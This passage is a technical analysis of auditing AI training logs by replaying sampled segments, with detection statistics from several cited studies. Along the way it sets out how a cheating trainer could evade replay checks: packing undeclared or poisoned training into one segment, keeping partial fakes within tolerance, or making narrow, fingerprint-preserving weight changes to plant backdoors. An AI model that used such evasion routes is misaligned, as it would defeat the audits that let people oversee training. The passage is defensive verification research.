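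Berghoff objects to his own example that an attacker who manipulates very few transitions can feed the network only a little poisoned data, perhaps too little for the attack to work. The attacker in the example controls five of 2,500 transitions, or 0.2% of the declared training. If an effective attack needs a much larger share, the opposing view's fixed number of replays is enough.

He then points out that the attacker can get around this objection by also lying about how many steps a segment contains. In the invented log, each segment declares 100 steps. The prover could start from checkpoint 416, train for 5,000 steps on poisoned data, and record the result as checkpoint 417, with an ordinary list of 100 batches. The verifier could detect this only by replaying segment 417, because 100 honest steps from checkpoint 416 would produce a different checkpoint. The prover would still fabricate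 only one segment, but that segment would contain fifty times as many steps of poisoned training as it declares.

This weakens Berghoff's first objection a good deal, because the number of fabricated segments no longer limits how much undeclared training the prover can do. The extra steps still take computing power, and they may move the weights conspicuously far between two checkpoints. According to Berghoff, the prover could hide such a jump by altering the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change over several transitions. That would make more segments false and give the verifier more chances to sample one.

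### How segment length sets the number of fakes

So far, D has been a given number. But if a prover fakes a certain number of training steps, D depends on how the log divides the run into segments.

In a run of a million steps, a prover might skip 1,000 consecutive steps and invent the checkpoints for them. Suppose the verifier has enough compute to replay 258,000 steps. If segments are 1,000 steps long and the skipped block coincides with one of them, the log has one fake among 1,000 segments. The verifier can replay 258 segments, which gives a 25.8% chance of catching the fake. If segments are 100 steps long, the same block covers ten of the log's 10,000 segments. The verifier can then replay 2,580 segments with the same compute, which gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten fakes.

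The verifier can also use shorter segments to save computing. The table shows what it takes to catch the same block with 95% probability.

| Steps per segment | Segments (N) | Fabricated segments (D) | Replays | Steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 950 | 950,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 2,588 | 258,800 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100 | 2,950 | 29,500 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,990 | 2,990 |

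The number of replays needed grows as segments get shorter, but only up to about 3,000, because the faked steps make up 0.1% of the run however the log divides it. Each replay covers fewer steps, so the share of the run replayed falls from 95% to 0.3%.

The block's position also matters. If it starts in the middle of a 1,000-step segment, it overlaps two segments instead of one, and 258 replays include at least one of them 45% of the time. But each is only partly fabricated, so a replay may be less likely to expose it. With 100-step segments, position makes little difference because the block overlaps ten or eleven segments.

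Suppose the prover again fakes 1,000 steps, but spreads them at random over the whole run, and that a replay exposes any segment with at least one faked step. With 1,000-step segments, about 632 of the 1,000 segments contain a faked step, and three replays are enough for 95% detection. With 100-step segments, about 950 of the 10,000 segments contain one, and the verifier needs 30 replays. The verifier recomputes 3,000 steps in both cases, so segment length doesn't change the amount of work. A prover who knows the segment boundaries therefore has good reason to pack its fakes into as few segments as possible. Shorter segments mainly help against a prover who does this.

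Shorter segments don't help against the extra steps that Berghoff described. A prover can put all the undeclared training between two neighbouring checkpoints, however close together they are. The number of false segments, D, is then one at every segment length, and recomputing 258,000 of a million steps catches the fake 25.8% of the time. A prover who skips 1,000 steps, by contrast, has nothing genuine to record for any segment in that block, so all of those segments are false.

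*Trusting What You Cannot See* applies the same reasoning to a published poisoning attack that used 1,401 poisoned training examples. If each block covers four training steps, these examples fill at least 22 blocks. A client who checks a random tenth of the blocks where data enter the model has a 90% chance of checking at least one of the 22. With blocks of eight steps, the examples would fit into 11 blocks, and the chance would fall to about 69%.

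Thinner cells have a similar effect on the altered weights in Llama 3.1 8B. If cells are two layers thick instead of four, the alteration touches two cells instead of one, and recomputing half of all cells catches it about 75% of the time instead of 50%. But smaller cells slow the provider's training. Record-keeping made training take 21% longer with the larger cells, and 36% longer with cells that were half as thick and covered half as many steps. The paper therefore recommends that client and provider negotiate the size of the cells as a security setting, along with the share the client will check.

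For logs made of full checkpoints, storage is the main limit. Berghoff estimates that a network with about 134 million weights, which is small by current standards, needs up to 2 gigabytes per checkpoint, including the optimizer's running averages and the hashes. For the run of a million steps, segments of 1,000 steps would take about 2 terabytes, segments of 100 steps about 20 terabytes, and a checkpoint after every step 2,000 terabytes.

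Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid most of this storage by recording a short fingerprint of the weights after every training step instead of a full copy. Only the steps that the verifier selects at random need to be replayed. They tested the method on language models with up to about 2 billion weights, and in their largest test, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Their security guarantee depends on the number of invalid steps in the log, not on the fraction of the run they make up. Because every step is recorded, a prover who skips 1,000 steps leaves 1,000 separate invalid steps in the log.

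## Does the way segments are drawn change the answer?

Whether segments are drawn with or without replacement does not determine whether the number of replays grows with the run. It affects the result noticeably only when the verifier has to replay a large share of the log. The case for a small fixed number of replays uses the binomial formula, for draws with replacement, and the case for a growing number uses the hypergeometric formula, for draws without it. That difference does not cause the disagreement, so a verifier cannot settle it by choosing a sampling method.

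This also holds when the verifier decides independently, with the same probability p, whether to replay each step or segment.

### Drawing with and without replacement

If 1% of a long log is fake, sampling with replacement takes only slightly more draws than sampling without it. For a 95% chance of sampling at least one fake segment from a log of 10,000, the verifier needs 294 replays without replacement and 299 draws with it.

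The difference is larger when fakes are rare. If 5 of 1,000 segments are fake, the verifier needs 450 replays without replacement and 598 draws with replacement, about a third more. The extra draws are repeats, because 598 draws with replacement reach only about 450 different segments on average. A verifier that skips segments it has already replayed therefore does about the same work under both methods.

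### Checking each step independently

Suppose the verifier checks each training step with probability p. A faked step then escapes with probability 1 − p. Since the decisions are independent, D faked steps all escape with probability (1 − p)^D, and the detection probability is

1 − (1 − p)^D

This formula is exact for a run of any length. It has the same form as the binomial formula (1 − f)^n, where f is the share of the log that is fake and n is the number of draws, but in (1 − p)^D, p is the share of the log that the verifier checks on average and D is the number of faked steps. At p = 1%, the prover has to fake at least 299 steps for the verifier to have a 95% chance of catching it. With 100 faked steps the chance is 63%, and with ten it is just under 10%.

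The number of checks is now random. In the invented run of 100,000 steps, a rate of 1% gives 1,000 checks on average, and between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of runs. This variation slightly lowers the probability of detection, because a shortfall in checks lowers it more than an equal surplus raises it. Xia and colleagues give both formulas for a log of 200 steps. If one, five or ten steps are bad, ten draws without replacement catch at least one of them with probability 5.00%, 22.83% or 40.85%. Independent checks at a rate of 5%, also ten on average, give 5.00%, 22.62% and 40.13%.

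An advantage of checking each segment independently is that the verifier doesn't need to know how long the run will be. To draw 299 segments from a log, it has to know how many there are, so it must wait for the run to end or rely on an announced length. Independent checks can start with the first segment, and the rate stays valid if the prover stops early or trains for longer than planned. They also avoid a problem that Nguyen and colleagues described for logs committed one part at a time, where a prover who has seen the last draw can safely fabricate the rest. Independent checks have no last draw, because the next segment is as likely to be checked as any other, however many checks have already happened.

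The table compares the three methods at 95% detection. For independent checks, it shows the average number at the lowest sufficient rate.

| Segments | Fakes | Replays without replacement | Independent checks, on average | Draws with replacement | Different segments among those draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 | 950 | 2,995 | 950 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 450 | 451 | 598 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 259 | 299 | 259 |
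| 10,000 | 10 | 2,588 | 2,589 | 2,995 | 2,588 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 295 | 299 | 295 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 | 300 | 299 | 299 |

If repeated draws of the same segment aren't counted, the methods never differ by more than one replay. With every method, the number of replays grows in proportion to the length of the log if the number of fabricated segments stays fixed, and hardly grows if the fabricated share stays fixed. Which assumption is right depends on how many segments a cheat has to fabricate, and no sampling formula can determine that.

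For independent checks, the disagreement is about which rate p to use. A verifier guarding against a fixed number of fakes has to keep p constant, so its work grows with the run. If it is guarding against a fixed fraction f instead, it can set p to about 3/(fN), which falls as the run gets longer and keeps the number of checks at about 3/f.

### One expected catch is not a likely catch

If a verifier replays a fraction p of the steps, a prover who fakes 1/p steps will be caught once on average. Rough estimates often treat 1/p as the number of faked steps at which cheating stops being safe. For example, suppose a data centre sets aside 1% of its computing power for replay, and each replay takes ten times as much computing power as the original computation because it runs on the verifier's own type of hardware. The verifier can then replay one computation in a thousand, so by the rough estimate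 the prover can get away with about a thousand illicit computations.

The chance that a thousand illicit computations all go undetected is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so the chance of detection is only 63%, even though the verifier makes one catch on average. The verifier makes exactly one catch in another 37% of cases and two or more in the remaining 26%. The extra catches raise the average without raising the chance of detection. For a 95% chance of at least one catch, the prover would have to run 2,995 illicit computations, and for 99%, 4,603.

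The factor of three is the same at any low rate. If the verifier checks one computation in a billion, it has a 63% chance of catching at least one of a billion illicit computations, and a 95% chance if there are three billion.

Estimates like this one concern inference, or running a finished model to answer requests. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. Inference-only verification aims to show that the monitored computers run only permitted models, which could support a pause on training. Training verification checks that training keeps to agreed limits, such as a cap on computing power. Lui considers training verification more demanding, but it would allow some training to continue.

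For inference, a factor of three hardly matters if each computation is small, since 3,000 small illicit computations are probably about as harmless as 1,000. It matters more in a training log, where a few fabricated segments may be enough to do harm. If a verifier sized a training audit to expect one catch at a given amount of fabrication, it would miss that amount 37% of the time.

### Training Witnesses: checking 1% of steps during training

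Liu and Sharma built independent checks into the training process. A program on the trainer's own machines records every step and replays about one in a hundred while training goes on. The verifier then checks the resulting record and doesn't have to replay anything itself. For each training step, the program works as follows:

1. Before the step, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state and hashes of the declared batch.
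2. After the step, it records a fingerprint of the new weights and a hash of the new optimizer state.
3. It puts these records through a hash function, together with the previous entry in the log and a number that is unique to the run. It turns the result into a random number between 0 and 1, and it checks the step if that number is at most p.
4. To check a step, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared training code on the declared batch, and compares the fingerprint and the full optimizer state with the recorded ones. It also picks one weight at random and writes the recorded and recomputed values into the log.
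5. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one.

The random number depends on the records of the step, so it can't exist until the trainer has committed to the result. The trainer therefore can't wait to see whether a step will escape replay before deciding whether to cheat. It might still try many slightly different fakes until one escapes. To prevent this, the hash function uses a secret that the trainer doesn't know, and the program changes the secret after each use.

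For the fingerprint, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns and hashes the much smaller result.

Liu and Sharma tested the system by replacing declared sequences of text in the training data, adding undeclared ones and leaving out declared ones. With 1% of steps checked, it detected all three kinds of tampering almost every time at the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model. The measured detection rates almost exactly matched the theoretical ones.

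They also ran the statistical test of Choi and colleagues, which looks for signs that a model has memorised its declared data. It detected less, and it couldn't reliably detect added data, because a model can show every sign of having seen the declared data and also have trained on other data.

Liu and Sharma spread the altered data evenly over the run, which helps the verifier. Suppose a trainer adds 256 undeclared sequences. If it puts one in each of 256 steps, checking 1% of steps catches the trainer with 92% probability. If it puts 64 in each of four steps, the probability is 4%.

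The earlier figure of at most 19% extra training time includes the checks at this rate. On a single fully loaded chip, training reached a share of the chip's theoretical speed that was less than 3% lower. The log grows with each step, but the verifier can read it as a stream, so checking a long run takes no more memory than checking a short one.

Because the checks run on the trainer's machines, the trainer must not be able to alter the checking program. Liu and Sharma ship its critical part as deliberately scrambled code and assume that the trainer can neither change nor imitate it. A cryptographic proof of the program's execution could replace this assumption but would be slower. They did not commission a professional security audit, but they asked the language model Kimi K3 to produce a false record that would pass as valid, and it had not succeeded after eight hours.

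### What the soundness theorem adds

By the simple formula, a log with k faked steps passes with probability (1 − p)^k. Liu and Sharma prove a bound of the same form. A log with at least k invalid steps passes with probability at most ε^k, where, apart from a negligible term for broken cryptography,

ε = 1 − p · g/M

M is the number of weights in the model, and g is the smallest number of weights a forger can change without changing the fingerprint. Since g is smaller than M, the bound is weaker than the simple formula.

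The fraction g/M comes from the forger's best case, a fake that leaves the fingerprint intact, if the forger can find one. Only the comparison of one random weight can expose such a fake, and if the fake alters g of the M weights, the comparison picks an altered one with probability g/M. If a fake changes the fingerprint, any check exposes it, so it escapes only when the program doesn't check that step, which has probability 1 − p.

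For large models this fraction can be tiny. If a model has a billion weights, g is 101 and p is 1%, then ε is about 1 − 10⁻⁹. The theorem then guarantees 95% detection only after about three billion invalid steps, far more than any training run contains, so it gives no practical protection against such narrow changes.

The simple formula is still a good estimate for ordinary cheating. A training step on undeclared data shifts nearly every weight, so a check almost always exposes it, and each fake escapes with a probability close to 1 − p. To use the weak spot, a forger has to find a narrow change that also does something useful. Liu and Sharma searched for one in a model of 100 million weights, optimising it to behave differently on chosen malicious text while keeping its normal behaviour and fingerprint as close as possible to the original. They also tried restricting the search to changes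 that should leave the fingerprint the same in exact arithmetic. The fingerprint still exposed every altered model they reported. This is evidence about one search method on one fairly small model, and the proof doesn't extend it to others.

The theorem also covers a trainer who adapts, whereas the derivation of (1 − p)^D assumed that the trainer had fixed its fakes beforehand. Liu and Sharma bound the probability that each invalid step escapes detection, given that all earlier ones did. That probability is at most ε, whatever the trainer has learned so far, so a trainer gains nothing by watching the checks and deciding step by step whether to cheat again. The proof allows only one attempt per registered run, and an abandoned run counts as a failure.

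They also prove that an honest run always passes. The replay runs the same compiled code on the same machine as the original step, so it gives the same result.

### Checking some steps more often than others

So far, every step has had the same chance of a check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* and most other work on the subject calculate detection in this way, but a verifier who knows where cheating would pay most can shift its checks there. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) deals with training under differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. It gives the detection probability for independent checks at rates that vary from step to step:

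1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

with one factor for each faked step. The verifier can raise the rate in one phase of training and lower it in another while keeping the expected number of checks the same. The paper's experiments all use a single rate.

In the hypothetical run of 100,000 steps, checking every step at a uniform rate of 1% catches 20 faked steps with 18% probability, wherever they are. If the verifier instead checks the last 10,000 steps at 5% and the rest at about 0.56%, the average is still 1,000 checks, but the probability of catching 20 fakes rises to 64% if they are in the last phase and falls to 11% if they are elsewhere. This helps if a cheating prover has to fake steps in the last phase. Otherwise, a prover who knows the rates will put its fakes in the other 90,000 steps.

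Xia and colleagues use the training records to choose which steps to check. The company that trains the model reports the average error and the size of the weight update for each step. After the company has committed to the log, the auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these values are. About 80% of the draws go to the most unusual 15% of steps, and the rest go to random steps among the remainder. An unusual value doesn't count as evidence of cheating, since the auditor judges whether a step is false only by replaying it.

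They tried this on a language model with 7 billion weights, with five altered steps among 200. When the company had secretly multiplied the learning rate by four in those steps, three of the five landed in the unusual group. The auditor then needed 19 draws for a 90% chance of hitting an altered step, against 74 with uniform draws. The ranking was less reliable when the company had skipped the weight updates instead. In two of three runs, none of the skipped steps landed in the unusual group, and the auditor needed 92 draws. In the third, one did, and the auditor needed 33.

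Nobody can calculate these numbers in advance without knowing which steps are fake. A company can also report smooth, unremarkable values for its false steps. Catching them then depends on the random draws from the rest of the log, which are fewer than in a uniform sample of the same size.

Cutting the number of draws reduces the computing by a smaller proportion. Xia and colleagues draw single steps but have a checkpoint only every five steps, so the auditor has to replay from the last checkpoint up to the chosen step. In one audit, the auditor had replayed 34 steps by the time it rejected the log on its eighth draw. In a timing test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, cutting the draws by 68%, from 37 to 12, reduced the audit time by 49%.

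Some of the extra replay is useful because it can expose fakes before the chosen step. With five skipped updates among 200 steps, ten uniform draws select at least one of them 23% of the time, but the replay covers at least one 55% of the time.

Liu and Sharma work out how often to save the full state when the program checks single steps at random. Saving more often adds time during training but shortens each check, because the program replays fewer steps to reach the checked one. If saving takes as long as one training step and the program checks 1% of steps, saving about every 14 steps minimizes the extra work. That work is then about 14% of the training time, split evenly between saving and replaying.

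## Does replay always expose a fabricated segment?

Most of the sample sizes so far assume a replay sensitivity, q, of 1, meaning that replaying a fabricated segment always exposes it. In practice q can be lower, because a segment with only a few false steps may stay within the verifier's tolerance, and a skilled forger may build a log to pass replay. An honest segment can also fail replay.

### The miss probability with imperfect replay

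For one draw to expose the fabrication, it has to land on a fabricated segment, which happens with probability f, and the replay then has to show a mismatch, which happens with probability q. Both happen with probability fq. If the verifier makes n draws from the whole log and the replays succeed or fail independently, the miss probability is

β = (1 − fq)^n

This is the binomial formula with fq in place of f. Fabrication in 1% of segments, replayed with a sensitivity of 0.5, is as hard to catch as fabrication in 0.5% of segments with perfect replay. The shortcut for 95% detection becomes n ≈ 3/(fq), so halving q doubles the sample. For f = 1% and q = 0.5, ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 is 597.7, so the verifier needs 598 replays, compared with 299 if replay were perfect.

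| Replay sensitivity (q) | Replays for 95% detection, f = 10% | Replays for 95% detection, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 299 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 332 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 598 |
| 0.25 | 119 | 1,197 |
| 0.1 | 299 | 2,995 |

A verifier who assumes replay is perfect and draws 299 segments expects a 95% chance of catching fabrication when 1% of segments are fabricated. If replay exposes a fabricated segment only half the time (q = 0.5), the chance is 78%.

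If some fabricated segments are harder to expose than others, the formula uses their average sensitivity, because each is equally likely to be drawn. Liu and Sharma's bound for independent checks, 1 − p · g/M for each invalid step, has the same form, with g/M as the sensitivity to the best possible fake.

The assumption of independence can fail, because a forger may have a method that stays within the verifier's tolerance on every segment. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that the forger has such a method. Then the chance of detection can't exceed 50%, even if the whole log is fake and the verifier replays all of it. Replaying more segments helps only if replay exposes some of the fakes.

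### A ceiling when only a few segments are fake

As long as q stays above zero and the fabricated fraction is fixed, the number of replays still doesn't depend on the length of the log. The effect is more serious for a fixed number of fakes. A verifier who replays n different segments hits a single fake with probability n/N and exposes it with probability

(n/N) × q

which is at most q. If q is 0.5, a verifier who repeats the entire training run still misses the fake half the time.

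If replay exposes each fake independently with probability q, replaying the whole log misses all D fakes with probability (1 − q)^D. At q = 0.5, four fakes escape 6.3% of the time and five escape 3.1% of the time, so the verifier can reach 95% detection only against five or more. With more fakes, the verifier can replay a random sample of n of the N segments, and the miss probability is roughly (1 − qn/N)^D. To catch ten fakes in a log of 10,000 segments with 95% probability, the verifier then needs about 5,180 replays, compared with 2,588 if replay always exposed a fake.

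Veterinary surveys have the same problem, because a test can miss an infected animal. Cameron and Baldock extended the hypergeometric formula to imperfect tests, according to *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals*. The paper's example is a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. If a test detected each infected animal only half the time, testing all 100 would still miss all three 12.5% of the time.

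### A security bound with a sensitivity of one half

Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *SEDULity*, put such a factor into the security bound of a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Participants in their scheme earn the right to add to the ledger by training models. Each training task has many stages, and each verifier replays α of them at random. A prover who trains a share ρ of the stages honestly passes with probability at most

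(1 − κ + κρ)^α

where κ is the chance that checking a dishonest stage exposes it. Since f = 1 − ρ, the bracket equals 1 − κf, so this is the formula above with κ for q and α for n.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the bound by treating each check as effective with probability κ and worthless otherwise. If s checks are effective, the prover passes only if all s land on honest stages, which has probability at most ρ^s. Averaging ρ^s over the distribution of s and applying the binomial theorem gives the bound.

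In the basic version of SEDULity, κ is 1. It falls to 1/2 in a version designed to stop verifiers from reporting a pass without doing any work. In that version, the prover trains randomly selected stages with one of two alternative random seeds, which act as hidden flags, and verifiers earn extra for naming the right one. A verifier first replays a stage with the normal seed. If the result doesn't match, it tries one of the two flags at random. If that also fails, it reports the other flag without trying it, because it expects cheating to be rare. A prover who claims a flag on a fabricated stage therefore escapes half the time, when the verifier reports the claimed flag. A third replay would expose the fabrication, so the lower κ comes from skipping that replay, not from rounding.

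Zhao and colleagues also calculate what happens when five verifiers vote on each stage and some collude with the prover. If one colludes, κ falls from 1/2 to 5/16, and the verifiers have to check 60% more stages than with no collusion. If two collude, κ falls to 1/8, and they have to check 300% more than with no collusion.

With κ = 1/2, a prover who fabricates everything passes ten checks about once in a thousand attempts. Cao and colleagues prove that if honest training is profitable, it is the most profitable strategy when the penalty for cheating is at least 1/(2^α − 1) times the reward for the task, where α is the number of checks. That is 3.2% of the reward for five checks and 0.1% for ten. Such small penalties can deter cheating because a prover who fabricates only a few stages saves little. A prover who fabricates 1% of the stages still passes ten checks 95% of the time.

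Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some provers may want to sabotage a model no matter how much reward they lose. Their proposal has a second guarantee for this case, which limits the number of dishonest stages. In a task of 1,000 stages with 50 checks by one verifier, a prover who fabricates more than about 120 stages passes at most 5% of the time.

### Testing the formula on forged runs

Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with measured results. They trained three kinds of small neural network, each in three sizes of about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 weights. One sorted particle-physics data into signal and background. A convolutional network, a common design for images, told cats from dogs, and an autoencoder learned to reconstruct handwritten digits.

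The forger trained for the first 90%, 70% or 50% of the steps and committed the last genuine checkpoint for every remaining step. The verifier drew ten different segments of 50 steps each. For each kind of network and each amount of fabrication, there were 45 forged runs, five for every combination of three sizes and three random seeds. The table shows the range across the three kinds of network.

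| Fabricated share | Predicted to pass, (1 − f)^10 | Forged runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The formula predicts that about 16 of 45 runs with 10% fabrication pass. The counts for the physics network (17) and the autoencoder (14) are close to this, but 22 runs passed for the convolutional network. The bottom row is a weak test, because zero passes in 45 runs rules out only pass rates above about 6%.

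This experiment provides much more evidence about the draw than about replay sensitivity. Copied checkpoints always exceeded the tolerance, so q was 1 for every wholly fabricated segment. The verifier rejected all 810 other runs, in which the cheating trainer reversed the signs of some gradients or corrupted some of the training data. But this tampering affects every segment, so the verifier had ten chances to detect it in each run. Even with q = 0.5, only about one such run in a thousand would have passed.

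### The convolutional network that passed too often

The cat-and-dog runs had 4,150 steps, or 83 segments. A forger who stops after 90% of them has trained for 3,735 steps, which is 74 full segments and 35 steps of the next. The log then contains 74 honest segments, one partly fabricated segment and eight wholly fabricated ones. Ten draws miss all nine false segments with probability

(73/83) × (72/82) × … × (65/75) = 29.5%

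Without the partly fabricated segment, the product has eight factors and equals 34.1%. The chance that a forged run passes lies between these two values, depending on how often replay exposes that segment.

Nguyen and colleagues traced which segments the verifier drew in all 22 runs that passed. In 21 of them, it drew no false segment. In the other, it drew the partly fabricated segment, which passed because the tolerance was loose.

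If each run has a 29.5% chance of drawing no false segment, a verifier should draw none in about 13 of 45 runs. The chance of this happening in 21 or more runs is 1.1%. If the partly fabricated segment is counted as always passing, about 15 runs should pass, and the chance of 22 or more passing is 2.8%. The convolutional network's result is also the most extreme of three. The chance that at least one of three results would deviate as far as 21 does is about 3%, so bad luck is unlikely but possible.

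Failed replays can't explain the excess, because in 21 of the runs there was no false segment for the verifier to replay. Nguyen and colleagues give no reason for it. Their draws came from seeded random numbers, but they don't say whether networks of different sizes shared seeds. If some did, the 45 runs would contain fewer than 45 separate draws, and one lucky draw could count several times. Over all amounts of fabrication, the full procedure accepted 8, 6 and 9 forged convolutional networks of the three sizes. The draws therefore can't have been identical for all sizes, but some may have overlapped.

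### Partly fabricated segments

Only one false segment passed, with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65. It was missing the last 15 of its 50 steps. If training moved the weights in a straight line, the error would have been 15/50, or 0.30. If each step went in a random direction, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the error would have been √(15/50), or 0.55. The measured error is close to the second estimate.

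By the same estimate, a tolerance of 0.65 would pass any segment with up to 42% of its steps missing. A prover could then train for only 29 of the 50 steps in every segment without failing a replay. Every segment would be fabricated, but q would be zero, so a larger sample would not help. This extrapolates from a single segment, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test such a prover. Their tolerances for the convolutional network ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, because its calculations don't repeat exactly on graphics chips. By the same estimate, a tolerance of 0.05 would expose even one missing step in 50.

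Choi and colleagues found replay more sensitive when they compared it directly with honest replays. They trained a language model with 124 million weights in 18 segments of 1,000 steps and added undeclared data to one segment, either 50% more text of the declared kind or 5% computer code. In both cases, the replay ended noticeably farther from the recorded checkpoint than honest replays ended from each other. Their error measure divides by the average of the distances from the start to the recomputed end and from the start to the recorded end, so a copied checkpoint has an error of 2, instead of 1 under Nguyen and colleagues' measure.

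They warn, however, that their method can't detect very small changes to the weights, which may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. A prover who needs only one fabricated segment may also need only a small change in it. The verifier is then unlikely to draw that segment, and unlikely to detect the fabrication by replaying it.

A verifier can avoid the tolerance by requiring an exact match, as Donaghy and colleagues did. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps of language models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched exactly. The verifier needs the same type of chip and the same software as the prover. Making the calculation repeatable and keeping all the records made training take 13% to 50% longer for a model with 7 billion weights, depending on the length of the training texts.

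Even exact replay exposes only what the verifier compares. In a small test by Xia and colleagues, a forger fabricated step 7 of a 20-step run, and an early version of their checker accepted forged records for steps 8 and 10. The corrected version always replays from the last checkpoint, here step 5, so it recomputes step 7 and rejects both records. They also found that a company can adapt a different model without detection if the records don't identify the original one.

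Nguyen and colleagues point out a similar gap in their method. The prover commits the start and end of each segment separately, and nothing requires the segments to join up or to end at the submitted model. A prover could therefore commit a genuine run and submit a model from a different one, and every replay would pass. The verifier can close this gap by checking that the hash of each segment's end matches the hash of the next segment's start, and that the hash of the last segment's end matches the hash of the submitted model.

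### False alarms and the acceptance number

Suppose an honest segment fails replay with probability 0.1%. An honest log then passes all 299 replays with probability 0.999^299, or 74%, so the basic rule wrongly rejects it 26% of the time. To keep wrongful rejections below 5% with 299 replays, the verifier needs a false-alarm rate per segment below about one in 5,800.

In a log with fabricated fraction f, a draw leads to a failed replay with probability

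fq + (1 − f)a

where a is the false-alarm rate. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* uses the same expression for surveys with an imperfect medical test. The second term slightly raises the chance of rejecting a fabricated log, but the verifier can't rely on it as evidence, since an honest log produces such failures too.

One remedy is to tolerate a few failures. If the acceptance number c is 1, the verifier rejects the log only after two failed replays. A fabricated log then passes if the sample contains no fakes or exactly one, which for q = 1 has probability

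(1 − f)^n + n · f · (1 − f)^(n−1)

For f = 1% and n = 473, the two terms are 0.9% and 4.1%, which add up to just under 5%. The verifier therefore needs 473 replays instead of 299, and wrongly rejects an honest log about 8% of the time instead of 26%. The table gives the same calculation for higher acceptance numbers.

| Failures tolerated (c) | Replays for 95% detection of 1% fabrication | Honest logs wrongly rejected |
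|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.8% |

This works because fabricated segments are ten times as common in the fabricated log as false alarms are in the honest one. If honest segments failed replay 1% of the time, an honest log would have the same failure rate as a log with 1% fabrication and perfect replay, so sampling could not distinguish them.

The verifier therefore has to know its false-alarm rate. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* describes the same difficulty in surveys for the pork tapeworm. To be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of people are infected, a survey of 500 people has to find fewer than 15 positives. Health officials who overestimate the false-positive rate set this limit too high and may declare an infected region free of disease. If they underestimate the rate, the limit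 is too low, and they may conclude that a disease-free region is still infected.

A verifier can measure false alarms by replaying honest segments of its own. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, replaying ten segments from each honest convolutional network wrongly failed 3% of the networks. If every segment carried the same independent risk, 299 replays would reject about 60% of honest runs. But the risks may not be independent, because the tolerance comes from a single run by the verifier. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with new verifier runs, replay caused no false alarms. An unlucky tolerance can therefore cause several false alarms at once, and the table above is then too optimistic.

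Xia and colleagues found no mismatch in their 2,100 steps, but by the rule of three this only rules out mismatch rates above about 0.14% per step. A 100-step segment could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 13%. The better reason to expect few false alarms from exact replay is that the same chips and software carry out the same operations in the same order.

False alarms cause the most trouble when fakes are rare. To catch ten fakes among 10,000 segments, the verifier replays 2,588 segments. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest log produces 2.6 failures on average, and the basic rule rejects it 92% of the time. The fabricated log produces only about twice as many failures. Tolerating failures makes a single fake harder to catch, since a verifier with c = 1 could replay the entire log, find the one fabricated segment and still accept the log.

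### Replaying a failed segment again

A verifier can often avoid a higher acceptance number by replaying any segment that fails and rejecting the log only if that segment fails again. If false alarms are independent and occur 0.1% of the time, an honest segment fails twice in only one in a million draws. With 299 replays, the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest log falls from 26% to 0.03%, and an honest log needs only 0.3 extra replays on average. A fake that always fails replay also fails the second time, so the extra check doesn't reduce the chance of detecting it.

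The method needs more draws if replay is unreliable for fakes as well as for honest segments. If a fake fails each replay independently with probability 0.5, it fails twice in a row with probability 0.25. For f = 1%, the verifier then needs 1,197 draws for 95% detection, instead of the 598 it would need if one failure were enough.

Repetition doesn't help when the false alarm has a lasting cause. If the verifier's chips add numbers in a different order from the prover's, an honest segment may fail every time. The verifier then has to replay it on the prover's type of chip or examine it in smaller pieces. Choi and colleagues suggest a procedure that could work here, although they intend it for verifiers who lack the resources to replay whole segments. The prover reruns the segment and saves checkpoints closer together, and the verifier replays some of the shorter pieces, repeating the process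 if necessary. A false step is also easier to detect in a shorter piece. By the square-root estimate, one missing step causes an error of 0.1 in a segment of 100 steps and 0.32 in a piece of ten.

Replaying a segment that has already passed can catch a fake the verifier missed, but replaying a new segment is usually a better use of computing. At f = 1% and q = 0.5, replaying a passed segment exposes a fake about 0.25% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a new one. Repetition becomes useful only when the verifier has no new segments left. With a single fake and q = 0.5, the verifier would have to replay the entire log five times to reach 97% detection, which takes five times as much computing as the original run.

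Replaying a segment again can expose a fabrication that passed the first time only if the replays differ by chance. The partly fabricated segment in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues would almost certainly pass again. Its error was 0.58, and the tolerance was 0.65. That tolerance was ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest replays, so rounding differences would probably shift the segment's error by no more than about 0.065.

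## Do several inspections add up?

A second inspection of the same log can catch fabrication that the first missed, because it draws new segments. Replaying the same segment twice seldom exposes anything new. Several verifiers may check one log, or one verifier may return every month. The prover may also get several attempts, which raises the chance that a fabricated log passes.

### Multiplying the miss probabilities

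A fabricated log survives a series of inspections only if every one of them misses. If each inspector draws at random without regard to the others, and any failed replay is enough to reject the log, the combined miss probability of m inspections is the product of the separate ones:

β = β₁ × β₂ × … × βₘ

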